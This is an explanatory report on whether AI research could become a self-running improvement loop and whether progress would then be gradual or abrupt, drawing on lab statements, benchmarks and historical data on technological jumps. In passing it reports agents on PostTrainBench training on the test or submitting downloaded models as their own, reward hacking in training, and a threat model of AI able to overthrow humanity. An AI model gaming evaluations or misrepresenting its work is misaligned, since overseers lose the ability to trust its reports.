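# Could AI research become a self-running loop, and would progress then be gradual or abrupt?

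## What a self-improvement loop is, and what gradual and discontinuous mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do a large part of the work of building their successors. At Anthropic, the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code added to its codebase as of May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes AI agents (models that use tools and run code on their own) that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. At both companies, people still choose the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. If AI took over that part too, AI systems would be building better AI systems, which would be better at building the next ones. This process is called recursive self-improvement. Researchers disagree about how close it is and whether progress would then speed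 up smoothly or jump.

### Good's argument, and what the "self" is

In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture at IBM, the statistician I. J. Good (1959) imagined a machine good enough to "be put to work designing an even better machine", and predicted an "explosion" from that point on. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) gave the argument its standard form. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

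In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) broke this argument into three premises: there will be AI as intelligent as an average human; soon after that, AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human; and soon after that, AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Good's reasoning supports the last premise. Chalmers qualified all three with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a disaster, a lack of interest, or somebody actively preventing it. He also pointed out that the argument assumes different systems can be compared on a single scale of intelligence, which a critic might well deny.

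Good's argument doesn't determine how large each step is or how long it takes. For Chalmers, "soon after" could mean decades later. He distinguished the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which AI designers develop faster processors and then run on them. Suppose processor speed doubles with every two years of work as the designers experience it. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, and the next takes six months. Physical limits would eventually stop the doubling, but without them the whole infinite series would finish within four years. Either explosion could happen without the other, so a person can accept all of Good's reasoning and still expect the improvement to take most of a century.

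Today, a laboratory builds each new language model using its code, data, chips, tests, staff and older models. This differs from Good's picture of one machine designing another. A language model does not improve itself by editing its own weights, the billions of numbers that training sets. Some experimental agents do rewrite their own code, but mostly they rewrite the harness, which is the layer of instructions, tools and memory around a model. The "self" in today's discussion is therefore the laboratory's whole development process. The self-improvement loop is one full cycle of that process: choosing what to try, building it, running it, judging the result and training the next model.

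### One turn of the loop

Economists who study automation often use O\*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American occupations into tasks. Its entry for computer scientists is too vague to be much use for studying frontier AI laboratories, so the research group Epoch AI made a list of tasks specific to them. Epoch AI's _Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D_ (2026) divides the work into more than sixty tasks in six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate.

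To see how they connect, suppose a researcher suspects that a model would learn mathematics more cheaply if training rewarded each correct step of a solution, not just a correct final answer. Someone must first decide to give the idea staff and compute (the processing power for training models and running experiments) that could have gone to another idea. Designing the experiment means deciding how big a test model to use, what to compare it with, and what result would count as success. Engineers then write the training code and build a dataset of worked solutions with each step marked right or wrong. During the training run, someone watches for faults, corrects the training when it goes wrong, and keeps the chips working.

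Suppose the new method reaches the old score with 25 units of compute, where the standard method needed 100. The researcher must then analyze the result to establish whether the gain is real. It might vanish on a larger model. Or the test model might have learned to write steps that only look right to whatever scores them. This would be reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. If the result holds up, the researcher shares it with colleagues, who try to refute it, and the laboratory decides whether to use the method in the training run for its next main model.

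The figures of 25 and 100 units of compute come from an illustration by Anthropic. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) transcribed a video for investors in which Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown explained what the company calls compute multipliers. With a fourfold multiplier, a laboratory can train the same model using 25 units instead of 100, or use all 100 to train a model that would previously have needed 400. Successive gains multiply, so two fourfold gains would make a sixteenfold gain. Brown expects Claude to find multipliers entirely by itself one day.

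So far the example is ordinary research and development. It becomes recursive only when the new model is used in the laboratory and does some of the six jobs better than the old model did. A model that was better at mathematics, but no better at fixing training code or anything else the laboratory needs, would add nothing to the next round of the loop. The phases also depend on one another, and OpenAI notes that a failure in any part of the process can hold back the entire loop. For example, faster coding does little for a laboratory that can't tell which of its experiments worked.

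Epoch AI cautions that its task list describes how people do AI research now. AI systems might not need to do some of the tasks, such as writing a memo of key findings for colleagues, and they might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research. A task list could then show large gaps in automation even though the loop was already running.

### How closed a loop is

Loop closure is the degree to which the cycle runs without human steps, from human-led to fully closed. Epoch AI rates each task separately, from 0, where AI adds nothing, through 3, where AI does large chunks of the task under close human direction, to 5, where AI does the task from end to end with little or no human involvement. A laboratory can therefore rate near the top in building and near the bottom in deciding, and a single figure for how automated its research is would hide that difference.

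Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, came at closure from the published research. They collected 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and sorted them along two axes. One axis is what the system improves:

- its behaviour in use, for example by revising a draft answer or rewriting its harness (393 papers);
- its own weights, by training on data or rewards that it generated (340);
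- its evaluator, which is whatever decides inside a loop whether a change counts as an improvement (318);
- the research process itself, by proposing and running experiments or searching for new algorithms (139).

The remaining 60 papers deal with theory, limits and safety.

The other axis is who checks the improvement. With a human in the loop, a person reviews every change, as when a programmer reads code an AI has suggested. With a human on the loop, an automatic check, such as a test suite, measures whether a change is better, while people audit the outcomes and control what goes into use. In a closed loop, the system generates, checks and applies its own changes without human review. Nearly everything in the collection has a human on the loop, and closed loops are rare in all four columns. This is good evidence about published research but weaker evidence about the companies nearest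 the frontier, because Chen and colleagues could see only what those companies chose to publish.

Chen and colleagues state that this second axis records who validates a change and takes the goal as given. This limits its use for judging a whole laboratory. A system that tuned a training recipe for weeks without supervision would count as closed even if a person had chosen the goal, the measure of success and the range of permitted changes. Under Epoch AI's six phases, such a system would have automated much of the building, running and analysing, but very little of the deciding. The full loop closes only when AI also supplies research judgement, the ability to choose which questions, experiments and results are worth pursuing.

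The survey's main distinction is between bounded self-refinement and open-ended self-improvement. Bounded self-refinement improves a system against a fixed, external evaluator. For example, an agent might rewrite a program until it passes a set of tests, at which point there is nothing left to gain. In open-ended self-improvement, the system also changes the criteria for improvement or the mechanisms that produce it, with no fixed outside standard. Chen and colleagues classify almost all current practice as bounded, and they find that loops improve most where the evaluator is most reliable.

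The survey's label for the open-ended kind is "open-ended recursive self-improvement", which can be confusing because Anthropic uses "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, regardless of who sets the standard of success. If a laboratory's models autonomously built each new generation to meet tests that people wrote, the loop would be recursive in Anthropic's sense but bounded in the survey's. Bounded improvement can still be harmful or fast. Two hundred separate bounded improvements to training, for example, could add up to a very different model.

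### Jumps, steepness and human involvement

People who argue about what happens once AI does the research often conflate three questions: whether capability jumps, how fast it rises, and whether the loop still needs humans.

The most usable definition of a jump comes from the research project AI Impacts. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure well above its earlier trend, and gives its size as the number of years the trend would have needed to get there. Computer chess had a discontinuity of just over five years in 2007. Large ones are rare. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) lists ten events in the history of technology that clearly delivered more than a century of earlier progress at once. The definition leaves some room for judgment, because someone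 has to choose the measure and decide how to extend the trend. It also has little to do with mathematical continuity. Issawiki's *Continuous takeoff* points out that one can draw even the most abrupt scenario as a continuous curve by zooming in far enough.

Progress is discontinuous when capability jumps in one step to a level that the earlier trend would have taken many years to reach. It is gradual when capability rises without such jumps, even if it rises very fast. Suppose a measure of AI capability starts at 1 and takes twelve months to double, and each later doubling takes a fifth less time than the one before.

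| Doubling | Months it takes | Months since the start | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12.0 | 12.0 | 2 |
| 2nd | 9.6 | 21.6 | 4 |
| 4th | 6.1 | 35.4 | 16 |
| 6th | 3.9 | 44.3 | 64 |
| 8th | 2.5 | 49.9 | 256 |
| 10th | 1.6 | 53.6 | 1,024 |

The ten doublings take under four and a half years, instead of the ten years they would have taken at the original pace. Capability doubles in the first twelve months and rises about 26-fold in the last twelve, yet no point on the curve looks like a break, because each doubling is only slightly quicker than the last. Someone who checked once a year might still think there had been a break. AI Impacts similarly observes that a feedback loop in which each step is a little faster than the last is not strictly a discontinuity, but could look much like one to the people living through it.

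By contrast, if a measure doubles every year until one new system multiplies it by 1,024 overnight, that is a discontinuity of ten years, because the jump equals ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Such a jump doesn't determine what happens next. Progress could return to one doubling a year or stall, and the chess jump of 2007, for example, did not set off an explosion.

The established terms describe all this poorly. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra says its speed is classically measured as the time from artificial general intelligence (AGI) to superintelligence, and adds that both terms are very slippery. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last: decades or centuries for a slow one, months or years for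 a moderate one, and minutes to days for a fast one. Paul Christiano's essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018), which shaped much of the later debate, instead used the pattern of economic growth. It defines a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles, and similarly if an eight-year doubling comes before the first two-year doubling.

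If the table tracked world output, it would easily pass Christiano's test for "slow", since each doubling after the first takes four-fifths as long as the one before. On Bostrom's timescale the same series is moderate, though most people would call a thousandfold rise in four and a half years fast. Even a takeoff that only just met Christiano's standard would have little precedent, because an economy growing at 3% a year takes about 23 years to double. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* looked for historical periods in which output failed his test and found two apparent cases, both before 3000 BC and one of them based on sparse records.

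In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, the LessWrong writer Raemon argues for dropping "slow" and saying "smooth" or "sharp" instead, because a smooth takeoff may well reach its later stages sooner. In a smooth takeoff, AI helps with AI research throughout, rather than contributing little until one late breakthrough. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* describes the same pattern: early systems speed up research a little, later ones do most of it, and the last stretch takes much less time than the first.

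Whether the loop still needs people is a separate question from how steep progress is and whether it jumps. In one future that Anthropic sketches, AI does most of the development work while people keep setting directions and judging results, and each person gets far more done. Progress could then be steep even with the loop still partly open. If the loop closes fully, Anthropic expects the pace to depend on how much compute is available and how fast the systems find ways to use it more efficiently, so a closed loop that was short of chips might progress slowly. A jump doesn't require a closed loop either, since a single insight that transformed AI overnight could come from a person.

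There are three positions in the debate over the loop's future. Anthropic leans toward the first, which is that most AI progress is incremental work of a kind that models already do well, so the parts of the loop are nearly ready and mainly need to be joined. Christiano expects progress to stay gradual even as AI takes over the research, because somebody will always build a slightly worse version of a powerful system first, and that version will already have changed the world. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky expects the trend to break, with the economy growing at about 5% a year until a sudden and lethal end.

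## The view that the parts are nearly ready and need only be joined

The fullest public case for this view is Jack Clark's *Automating AI Research*, the May 2026 issue of his newsletter Import AI. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic and heads its research arm, the Anthropic Institute. He thinks it more likely than not that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor with no human involved. In an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, he said a person could tell such a system "Make a better version of yourself" and it would do the whole job alone. Because the forecast is about what a system could do, it could come true even if every laboratory chose to keep people involved. Within a year or two, Clark expects a first demonstration in which a model well behind the frontier trains its own successor.

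Clark doesn't number his steps, but his argument runs roughly like this:

1. Most progress in AI is routine engineering. Researchers take a system that works, scale up some part of it, see what breaks, fix it and scale up again. They also run many variations on old experiments. Ideas that transform the field, such as the transformer (the design behind today's language models), are rare.
2. AI systems are mastering the engineering skills one after another.
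3. AI agents can combine these skills over long stretches of work, and can manage other agents.
4. An AI system that can train its own successor is therefore near.

### The engineering skills

Clark's evidence is mostly benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a fixed method of scoring. He grants that each has flaws and relies on the trend across all of them. For three he gives both a first score and a recent one:

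| Benchmark | Task | First score | Latest score in Clark's essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Fix a reported problem in real software | about 2% (late 2023) | 93.9% (by May 2026) |
| CORE-Bench | Reproduce a paper's results from its code | about 21.5% (September 2024) | 95.5% (December 2025) |
| MLE-bench | Compete in machine-learning contests | 16.9% (October 2024) | 64.4% (February 2026) |

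Each SWE-bench problem comes from an open-source project whose programmers have already solved it. The AI is given the problem report and the old code, and must write a change that passes hidden tests. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, the most widely used version, which has 500 problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its older models had often failed. Engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that rejected correct solutions. Every frontier model OpenAI checked could also recall some of the original fixes or problem texts word for word.

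If Clark's 93.9% is a score on SWE-bench Verified, as such figures usually are, the model failed only about 30 problems. The audit had found about 82 with faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve. The model must have passed at least 50 of those, either by guessing what the tests required or by remembering the answers. OpenAI still regards the benchmark's early years as a strong signal of progress, so most of the climb from 2% probably reflects real skill, but the last few points are very weak evidence of it.

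In CORE-Bench, the AI gets the code behind a published paper, installs the software the code needs, runs it and answers questions about the output. One of the benchmark's creators declared it solved in December 2025. The benchmark tests a fairly narrow skill, because the paper's researchers have already written the code. Rebuilding the experiment from the text alone would be harder.

For the contests, *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) uses 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model for a dataset. An AI's score is the share of competitions in which its entry earns a medal. Scores have kept rising since Clark wrote, and Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Humanize MLE Agents*, reached 78.2% in October. However, some tasks leak their answers. In one, a single data field gives away the outcome. Chan and colleagues mark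 entries whose developers say they used such leaks. In February 2026, the best marked entry scored 77.8%, against 61.3% for the best unmarked ones.

Kernels are the low-level programs that run operations such as matrix multiplication on a chip. Better kernels let a laboratory get more training out of the same chips, which directly helps it build the next model. Clark has no single score to track for kernels, so he points to a string of projects, including Meta's use of language models to write kernels for its own infrastructure. He cautions that kernel work suits AI unusually well because success is easy to verify. The same is true of Anthropic's internal test of speeding up training code, which he also cites.

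PostTrainBench comes closest to one turn of the self-improvement loop. An agent gets ten hours, one high-end chip and a small open model that has had only its basic training. It must fine-tune the model (train it further for a particular purpose) to score as high as possible on a given test. The benchmark uses four such models and seven tests, on subjects including mathematics, programming and health advice. When Clark wrote, the best agents scored 25% to 28%, compared with an average of 51% for the versions that the models' makers fine-tuned and released.

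By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model had reached 36.2% as an ordinary coding agent, and a team of cooperating agents in *TrainExplorer* (2026) had reached 39.0%. The small models score 7.5% before any fine-tuning, so the best agents now achieve about 72% of the human teams' improvement, up from a little under half in the spring. The comparison isn't quite fair to either side. The human teams had more time and computing power than the agents, which were limited to ten hours and one chip, but they had to make a single model good at everything, while an agent can train for one test at a time.

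The agents' results also vary widely around the average. In *TrainExplorer*, they scored 92% on function calling (using software tools correctly), compared with 85% for the makers' versions. On a test of difficult open-ended requests, they scored 35%, while the makers' versions scored 70%. Some agents have also tried to cheat. *PostTrainBench* describes agents that trained on the test they were supposed to prepare for, or downloaded a finished model and submitted it as their own.

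### Joining the skills

Clark's case that agents can string these skills together relies largely on measurements by METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Clark gives the time horizon as about 30 seconds in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours by spring 2026. Anthropic estimates that it now doubles roughly every four months, down from every seven. Clark adds that much of an AI researcher's work consists of tasks that take a few hours, such as cleaning data or launching an experiment, and that these are now within range. For larger projects, coding tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code let one agent delegate parts of the work to others.

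An agent that succeeds at each task only half the time is unlikely to complete a project made up of many such tasks. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) has tested agents on both individual steps and whole projects with AstaBench, a benchmark of scientific research. In its hardest section, an agent must turn a research idea into working code and a written report. According to Ai2's *AstaBench update* (2026), the best agent in August 2025 often got about 60% to 70% of the steps right but completed only 3% of the projects perfectly.

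Failures that compound across steps can produce a gap of that size. Suppose a project has eight steps that must all succeed, and an agent gets each one right 65% of the time. If the failures are independent, the agent finishes 0.65⁸ of its projects, or about 3%. With 90% reliability per step it would finish 43%, and with 99% it would finish 92%. Fairly modest progress on the steps can therefore turn a low completion rate into a good one, which helps Clark's case. But real projects are longer. Even with 99% reliability per step, an agent would finish a hundred-step project only 37% of the time, unless it can notice and fix its own mistakes.

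Newer models have improved a good deal on whole projects. In Ai2's April 2026 results, the end-to-end category was one of the two where top scores had risen most since August. But the best model on the parts was evidently not the best at joining them. GPT-5.5 led on coding, data analysis and the scientific literature, while Claude Opus 4.7 led on complete projects, where a Claude model did the judging.

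*The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, an essay on how AI tools speed up AI research, treats this coordination as one more task to automate. *TrainExplorer* gives this idea some support. A single agent running the GLM-5.2 model scored 31.7% on PostTrainBench. Dividing the same model into agents that plan, build and criticize raised the score to 39.0%, so the whole gain came from better organization. The single agent tended to settle on one training strategy and tinker with it, whereas the team switched strategies about four times as often. But the team drew its strategies from a library of more than 300 research papers, so it was making better use of existing ideas rather than inventing new ones.

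Li and colleagues found a similar problem on MLE-bench. As single agents worked, their responses became 30% to 45% shorter between the first two hours and the third to fifth hours, and their scores rose more slowly. When two different agents took turns, each starting with a cleared memory but sharing the same files, they scored an average of 3.3 percentage points higher than the stronger agent alone.

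Li and colleagues also compared three elaborate harnesses with the plain one supplied by the developer of the DeepSeek models. With an older DeepSeek model, two of the three did better than the plain harness. With a newer one, the plain harness earned medals in 77.1% of attempts, while the best elaborate one, given four times as long, earned them in 68.8%. This is about the best evidence for Clark's expectation that general progress will be enough to join the parts, since the stronger model did better without the specialized scaffolding that people had built for it. However, the comparison covers only sixteen tasks, each with a fixed measure of success, and running a whole laboratory unattended is much harder to test.

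### Whether it can do without new ideas

Clark doesn't think AI can yet invent radical new ideas. He thinks it could already automate perhaps all of engineering, but finds it unclear how much of research it can do. He argues that an uncreative system could still improve itself, though more slowly than a creative one.

This is plausible for one generation, because a laboratory can often build a better successor by scaling up and fixing what breaks. It is less obvious for the tenth generation. Routine work may fill most of a researcher's hours but account for a smaller share of the progress, because a rare idea can determine how much the routine work achieves for years afterwards. Clark himself says that ideas like the transformer can make AI dramatically more efficient with its resources. A loop without such ideas might make progress for a while and then run out of improvements that the current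 approach allows.

AI may also be unable to do all of the routine part. *MLS-Bench* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 140 tasks across 12 areas of machine learning. In each, the agent had to improve one component of a system and show that the improvement held in other settings and at other scales. The agents were far from reliably beating methods designed by people, and they were better at tuning existing methods than at inventing new ones. They also lacked the insight to plan and validate their claims. That is a problem even for a laboratory with no interest in radical ideas, because it must decide every week whether a gain on a small model will hold on a large one. These results date from May 2026, and newer models may well do better.

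The AI researcher Herbie Bradley objects to Clark's argument on similar grounds. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*, Bradley expects models to take over the work of junior research scientists, but not "research taste and creativity" or the ability to put together a coherent long-term agenda.

Clark did see early signs of creativity in mathematics. A team had tried a Gemini model on around 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and it produced 13 solutions, one of which the team thought mildly interesting. AI has since solved far more important open problems, so this part of his case is much stronger now than it was then. He warned, though, that mathematics and computer science might be unusually well suited to AI. A mathematician can check a proof soon after an AI produces it, whereas a laboratory may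 need months and a lot of compute to learn whether a research direction is any good.

Anthropic has two replies to the objection about judgement. The more confident one is that research taste may be another ability that AI lacks for a time and then acquires, as happened with explaining jokes. The more cautious one is that even if AI never acquires it, people would spend most of their time setting directions, which Anthropic estimates is less than a tenth of the work, and Claude would do the rest, so each researcher could steer far more projects. The cautious reply is easier to defend but supports a weaker conclusion, because it describes a much faster laboratory that still depends on people, while Clark forecasts a system that doesn't need them.

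Clark puts the chance of such a system at about 30% by the end of 2027 and 60% or slightly more by the end of 2028. These odds imply that if it hasn't arrived by the start of 2028, it has a little over a 40% chance of arriving that year. He says the 2027 figure is lower because AI research needs some creativity and unorthodox insight, which AI hadn't yet shown in a transformative way. If 2028 also passes without such a system, he would conclude that the current approach to AI has a fundamental deficiency and that progress will need human invention.

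### The laboratories' own versions

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, presents automation as a continuum. At first, people wrote all the code. From 2023 they copied snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 they used agents that could edit whole files. Agents now run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents. The last stage, in which Claude continuously improves Claude, is dated "20XX?". Clark co-wrote this account with his colleague Marina Favaro, so its agreement with his essay isn't independent support.

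Anthropic also compares Claude's progress to a career. A new employee fixes a broken button when asked. A more experienced one gets a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and works out the method. The most senior people decide what the team should build next. Claude can do much of the work at the first two levels, but Anthropic still sees large gaps when Claude has to choose the goals.

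From there the company sketches three futures:

- **The trend stalls.** Good research judgement might not come from more data and compute, or chips and electricity might run short. Today's models would still change a great deal as they spread through the economy. Anthropic considers this future unlikely, because none of the abilities it measures has yet levelled off.
- **Efficiency gains compound, with people still in charge.** A company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Its pace would depend on whatever hadn't sped up, a principle known in computing as Amdahl's law. If people needed 5% of the original time to set directions and AI did everything else instantly, the whole process could go at most 20 times as fast. Anthropic has already met a small version of this, since its staff can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it.
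- **The loop closes.** AI systems design their own successors, and people mostly oversee and check the work. Anthropic is least certain here about whether the systems would stay aligned, that is, keep acting as people intend. The occasional misbehaviour of today's models could compound from one generation to the next.

Anthropic thinks its evidence currently points to the second of these. This position is more moderate than Clark's odds might suggest, though the two are compatible if people remain in charge for only a few years.

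OpenAI has set target dates for automating AI research. Asked in October 2025 when AGI would arrive, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the term "hugely overloaded" and instead offered a goal of "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* quotes the exchange. The company also aimed to have an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and announced that month that it had met this goal.

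The intern only has to carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. In OpenAI's internal data, people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The researcher planned for 2028 would advance deep learning and alignment, but under human supervision, so OpenAI could meet that deadline without having the system that Clark predicts for the same year. OpenAI adds that it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and that a rapid version isn't necessarily something to pursue.

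Clark, Anthropic and OpenAI all have a stake in these claims. A company that seems close to automating its own research is attractive to investors and recruits, and Axios described the Anthropic Institute's research agenda on the subject as "also a positioning play". Clark counts the industry's ambitions as evidence. Besides the large laboratories, he mentions Recursive Superintelligence, a start-up that had just raised $500 million to automate AI research. This money and effort make progress more likely, but they also give many people a reason to describe the goal as close. The conflict of interest matters less for public benchmark scores, which anyone can look up, than for claims that no benchmark settles, above all the claim that routine engineering will be enough. OpenAI's intern is harder for outsiders to judge, because OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition and made the measurements.

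## The view that progress stays gradual even as AI joins the research

Even if Clark is right that the parts of the loop are nearly ready, progress need not jump when a laboratory joins them. People who expect progress to stay gradual disagree widely about how fast it will be. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano and others who reason like him expect it to speed up smoothly until it is very fast. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect change to take decades, because the rest of the world needs time to try AI out and adapt to it.

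### A slightly worse version comes first

Christiano expects weaker AI to change the world first because a worse version of something is easier to build than a good one, and a somewhat worse version of a transformative AI would have almost as big an impact. To quantify that earlier change, he uses an economic test in which world output doubles over four years before it doubles over one. He expects powerful AI to arrive in a world where "everything is already going crazy". He says people who expect an abrupt change imagine a world much like that of 2018, when he wrote, except that somebody is about to gain a decisive advantage.

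He answers most objections the same way. AI might improve itself, but a slightly worse AI will also improve itself, more slowly. Scaling up a trained model might produce a jump, but somebody will have trained a worse model first.

The objection Christiano takes most seriously is the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. If a slightly worse AI were like a chimp, it would be nearly useless, and the world would get little warning before the human-like version arrived. Christiano replies that evolution never selected chimps for their ability to do science, whereas companies will train even their weaker systems to be useful. This reply has held up well, since models that can't yet replace a researcher already write most of Anthropic's code.

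### A loop with no moment of closure

By this reasoning, the self-improvement loop would form gradually. Researchers would delegate a little more work to each new model, and the ratings on Epoch AI's scale would rise task by task. Research would already be moving quickly by the time AI took over the last task, and it might be hard to say in which month the loop began to run itself.

The forecaster Tom Davidson modelled a gradual handover of this kind across the whole economy. Astral Codex Ten reports that he predicted about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. The blog compares this to the slope of Mount Everest, which is continuous but still dangerously steep.

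The task-by-task account is weakest for the last tasks to be automated. If the few remaining human steps are holding up everything else, automating them could speed up research far more than any earlier handover did.

### How fast a smooth path can be

Planned Obsolescence's *Continuous doesn't mean slow* explains why the final stretch could be quick. Training a large model takes far more computing power than running it, so a laboratory that has just trained one can run an enormous number of copies.

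The post works this out for GPT-4, which was OpenAI's newest model at the time. Training took an estimated 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Spread over four months, that is about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. Producing one token (a word or part of a word) takes about 10¹² operations, so the same chips could produce 3 million tokens a second. At ten tokens a second per task, they could run 300,000 tasks at once.

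The post then assumes that each new generation has ten times as many parameters and ten times as much training data. Training needs 100 times the compute, but running each copy of the model needs only ten times as much, so the number of possible copies grows tenfold. After two generations, there could be about 30 million copies. If each were as good as an average OpenAI researcher, a research staff of 300 would in effect grow 100,000-fold, to 30 million.

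The best guess in the post is that AI would then take less than a year to go from expert level in AI research to being able to overthrow humanity, without any break in the trend. Counting 30 million AI researchers probably exaggerates the speed-up, because the chips running them aren't available for their experiments. But a small fraction of that speed-up would still leave little time to react, even if progress were smooth.

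### Jumps in the history of technology

Christiano says his argument has a great historical track record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. AI Impacts looked at the historical record more systematically, collecting inventions that might have caused jumps, from the cotton gin to penicillin, and examining 38 trends in about 21 areas. For each new data point, its researchers calculated how many years early it had arrived. For example, if a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, an invention that takes it to 800 represents 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years.

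They found 88 jumps of at least ten years of progress, including 39 of at least a century. But many of the trends were too noisy or sparse for a jump to mean much. Only 14 of the century-sized jumps clearly stood out from the earlier trend. Ten events caused these 14 jumps, which occurred in 12 of the 38 trends.

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes the ten:

- the Pyramid of Djoser;
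- the steamship Great Eastern;
- the first transatlantic telegraph cable;
- the second transatlantic telegraph cable;
- the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic;
- the George Washington Bridge;
- the Paris Gun, which shelled the city from 75 miles away in the First World War;
- the atomic bomb;
- the first intercontinental ballistic missile;
- a superconductor that works at over 90 kelvin, when theory had seemed to rule out anything above about 30.

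Some of these jumps achieved surprisingly little. The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it never filled its holds and lost money for years. The Paris Gun was only accurate enough to hit a target the size of a city. Jumps were most common in features, such as size or height, that are desirable but aren't a product's main purpose. The 16 trends of this kind averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. Even the atomic bomb, which was about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in explosive power per unit of weight, wasn't clearly an advance in explosive power per dollar.

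This pattern supports Christiano's view because his claim is about impact, and developers work hard to make AI useful. It suggests that scores on single benchmarks may jump while overall usefulness rises more steadily. Neither of the study's two AI trends, chess ratings and image recognition error rates, jumped by even ten years' worth of progress, although the image data included AlexNet, the 2012 system that set off the deep learning boom.

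It is less clear how well this applies to AI. AI Impacts deliberately chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it treats its frequencies as a loose upper bound. The base rate also depends on whether one measures jumps per year or as a share of progress. Large, clear jumps occurred about once per thousand years in the average trend, which implies a chance of about 1% in any given decade, but they accounted for 14% of all progress. The 14% would be a better guide if AI research compressed centuries of progress into that decade. Using the yearly rate assumes that AI will progress at an ordinary pace, which is the point in dispute.

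Measuring jumps in years also works poorly when a trend is as steep as AI's. If time horizons double every four months, a ten-year jump means 30 doublings, or about a billionfold increase. A two-year jump would be far too small for AI Impacts to count, yet it would transform AI research by raising a 12-hour time horizon to about 770 hours, or 19 working weeks.

So far, apparent jumps in AI have been much smaller than this. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* examines Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in spring 2026. On Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, Mythos seemed to deliver about six months of progress in two, a jump of about four months. Todd thought the most likely explanations were chance or an unusually large training run.

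The record is therefore a fair reason to doubt that AI will leap a century ahead of its trend, but it gives little evidence about a leap of two years. Also, none of these technologies did the research for its own successor, as AI might.

Grace also noticed that jumps tend to come with changes in the rate of progress. The rate changed sharply in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of those at least one sharp change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

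### When smooth progress produces a sudden result

Transatlantic flight shows how a jump can come from steady progress. In 1903 the Wright brothers' plane could fly at about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding ocean liner in 1909. Planes then improved in speed and range year by year, but they didn't affect the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly the whole way. The first to do so, in 1919, averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Missiles brought a similar jump in 1957. Grace points out that someone tracking the speeds of both rockets and planes could have predicted that jump.

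The loop may have a threshold. An AI system that does 90% of a research project still needs a person, while one that does all of it and repairs its own mistakes can run day and night in thousands of copies. If we measure progress by the research done without people, it would stay at zero for years and then rise sharply. A gradualist can reply that this is the wrong measure, since the 90% system is already very useful, just as early planes were useful long before they could cross an ocean. Which view is right depends on how much the remaining 10% slows down the rest of the work.

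The LessWrong post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* makes a similar point about economic growth. Suppose AI can substitute perfectly for human workers and AI output triples every year. The table shows what happens if human output stays at 100.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2.4% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7.1% |
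| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

AI grows at the same rate throughout, but total output changes little before the second year. It falls just short of doubling in the first four years, then doubles in the fifth. By Christiano's test, this narrowly fails to count as slow, but it would pass with a few percent of ordinary growth in human output.

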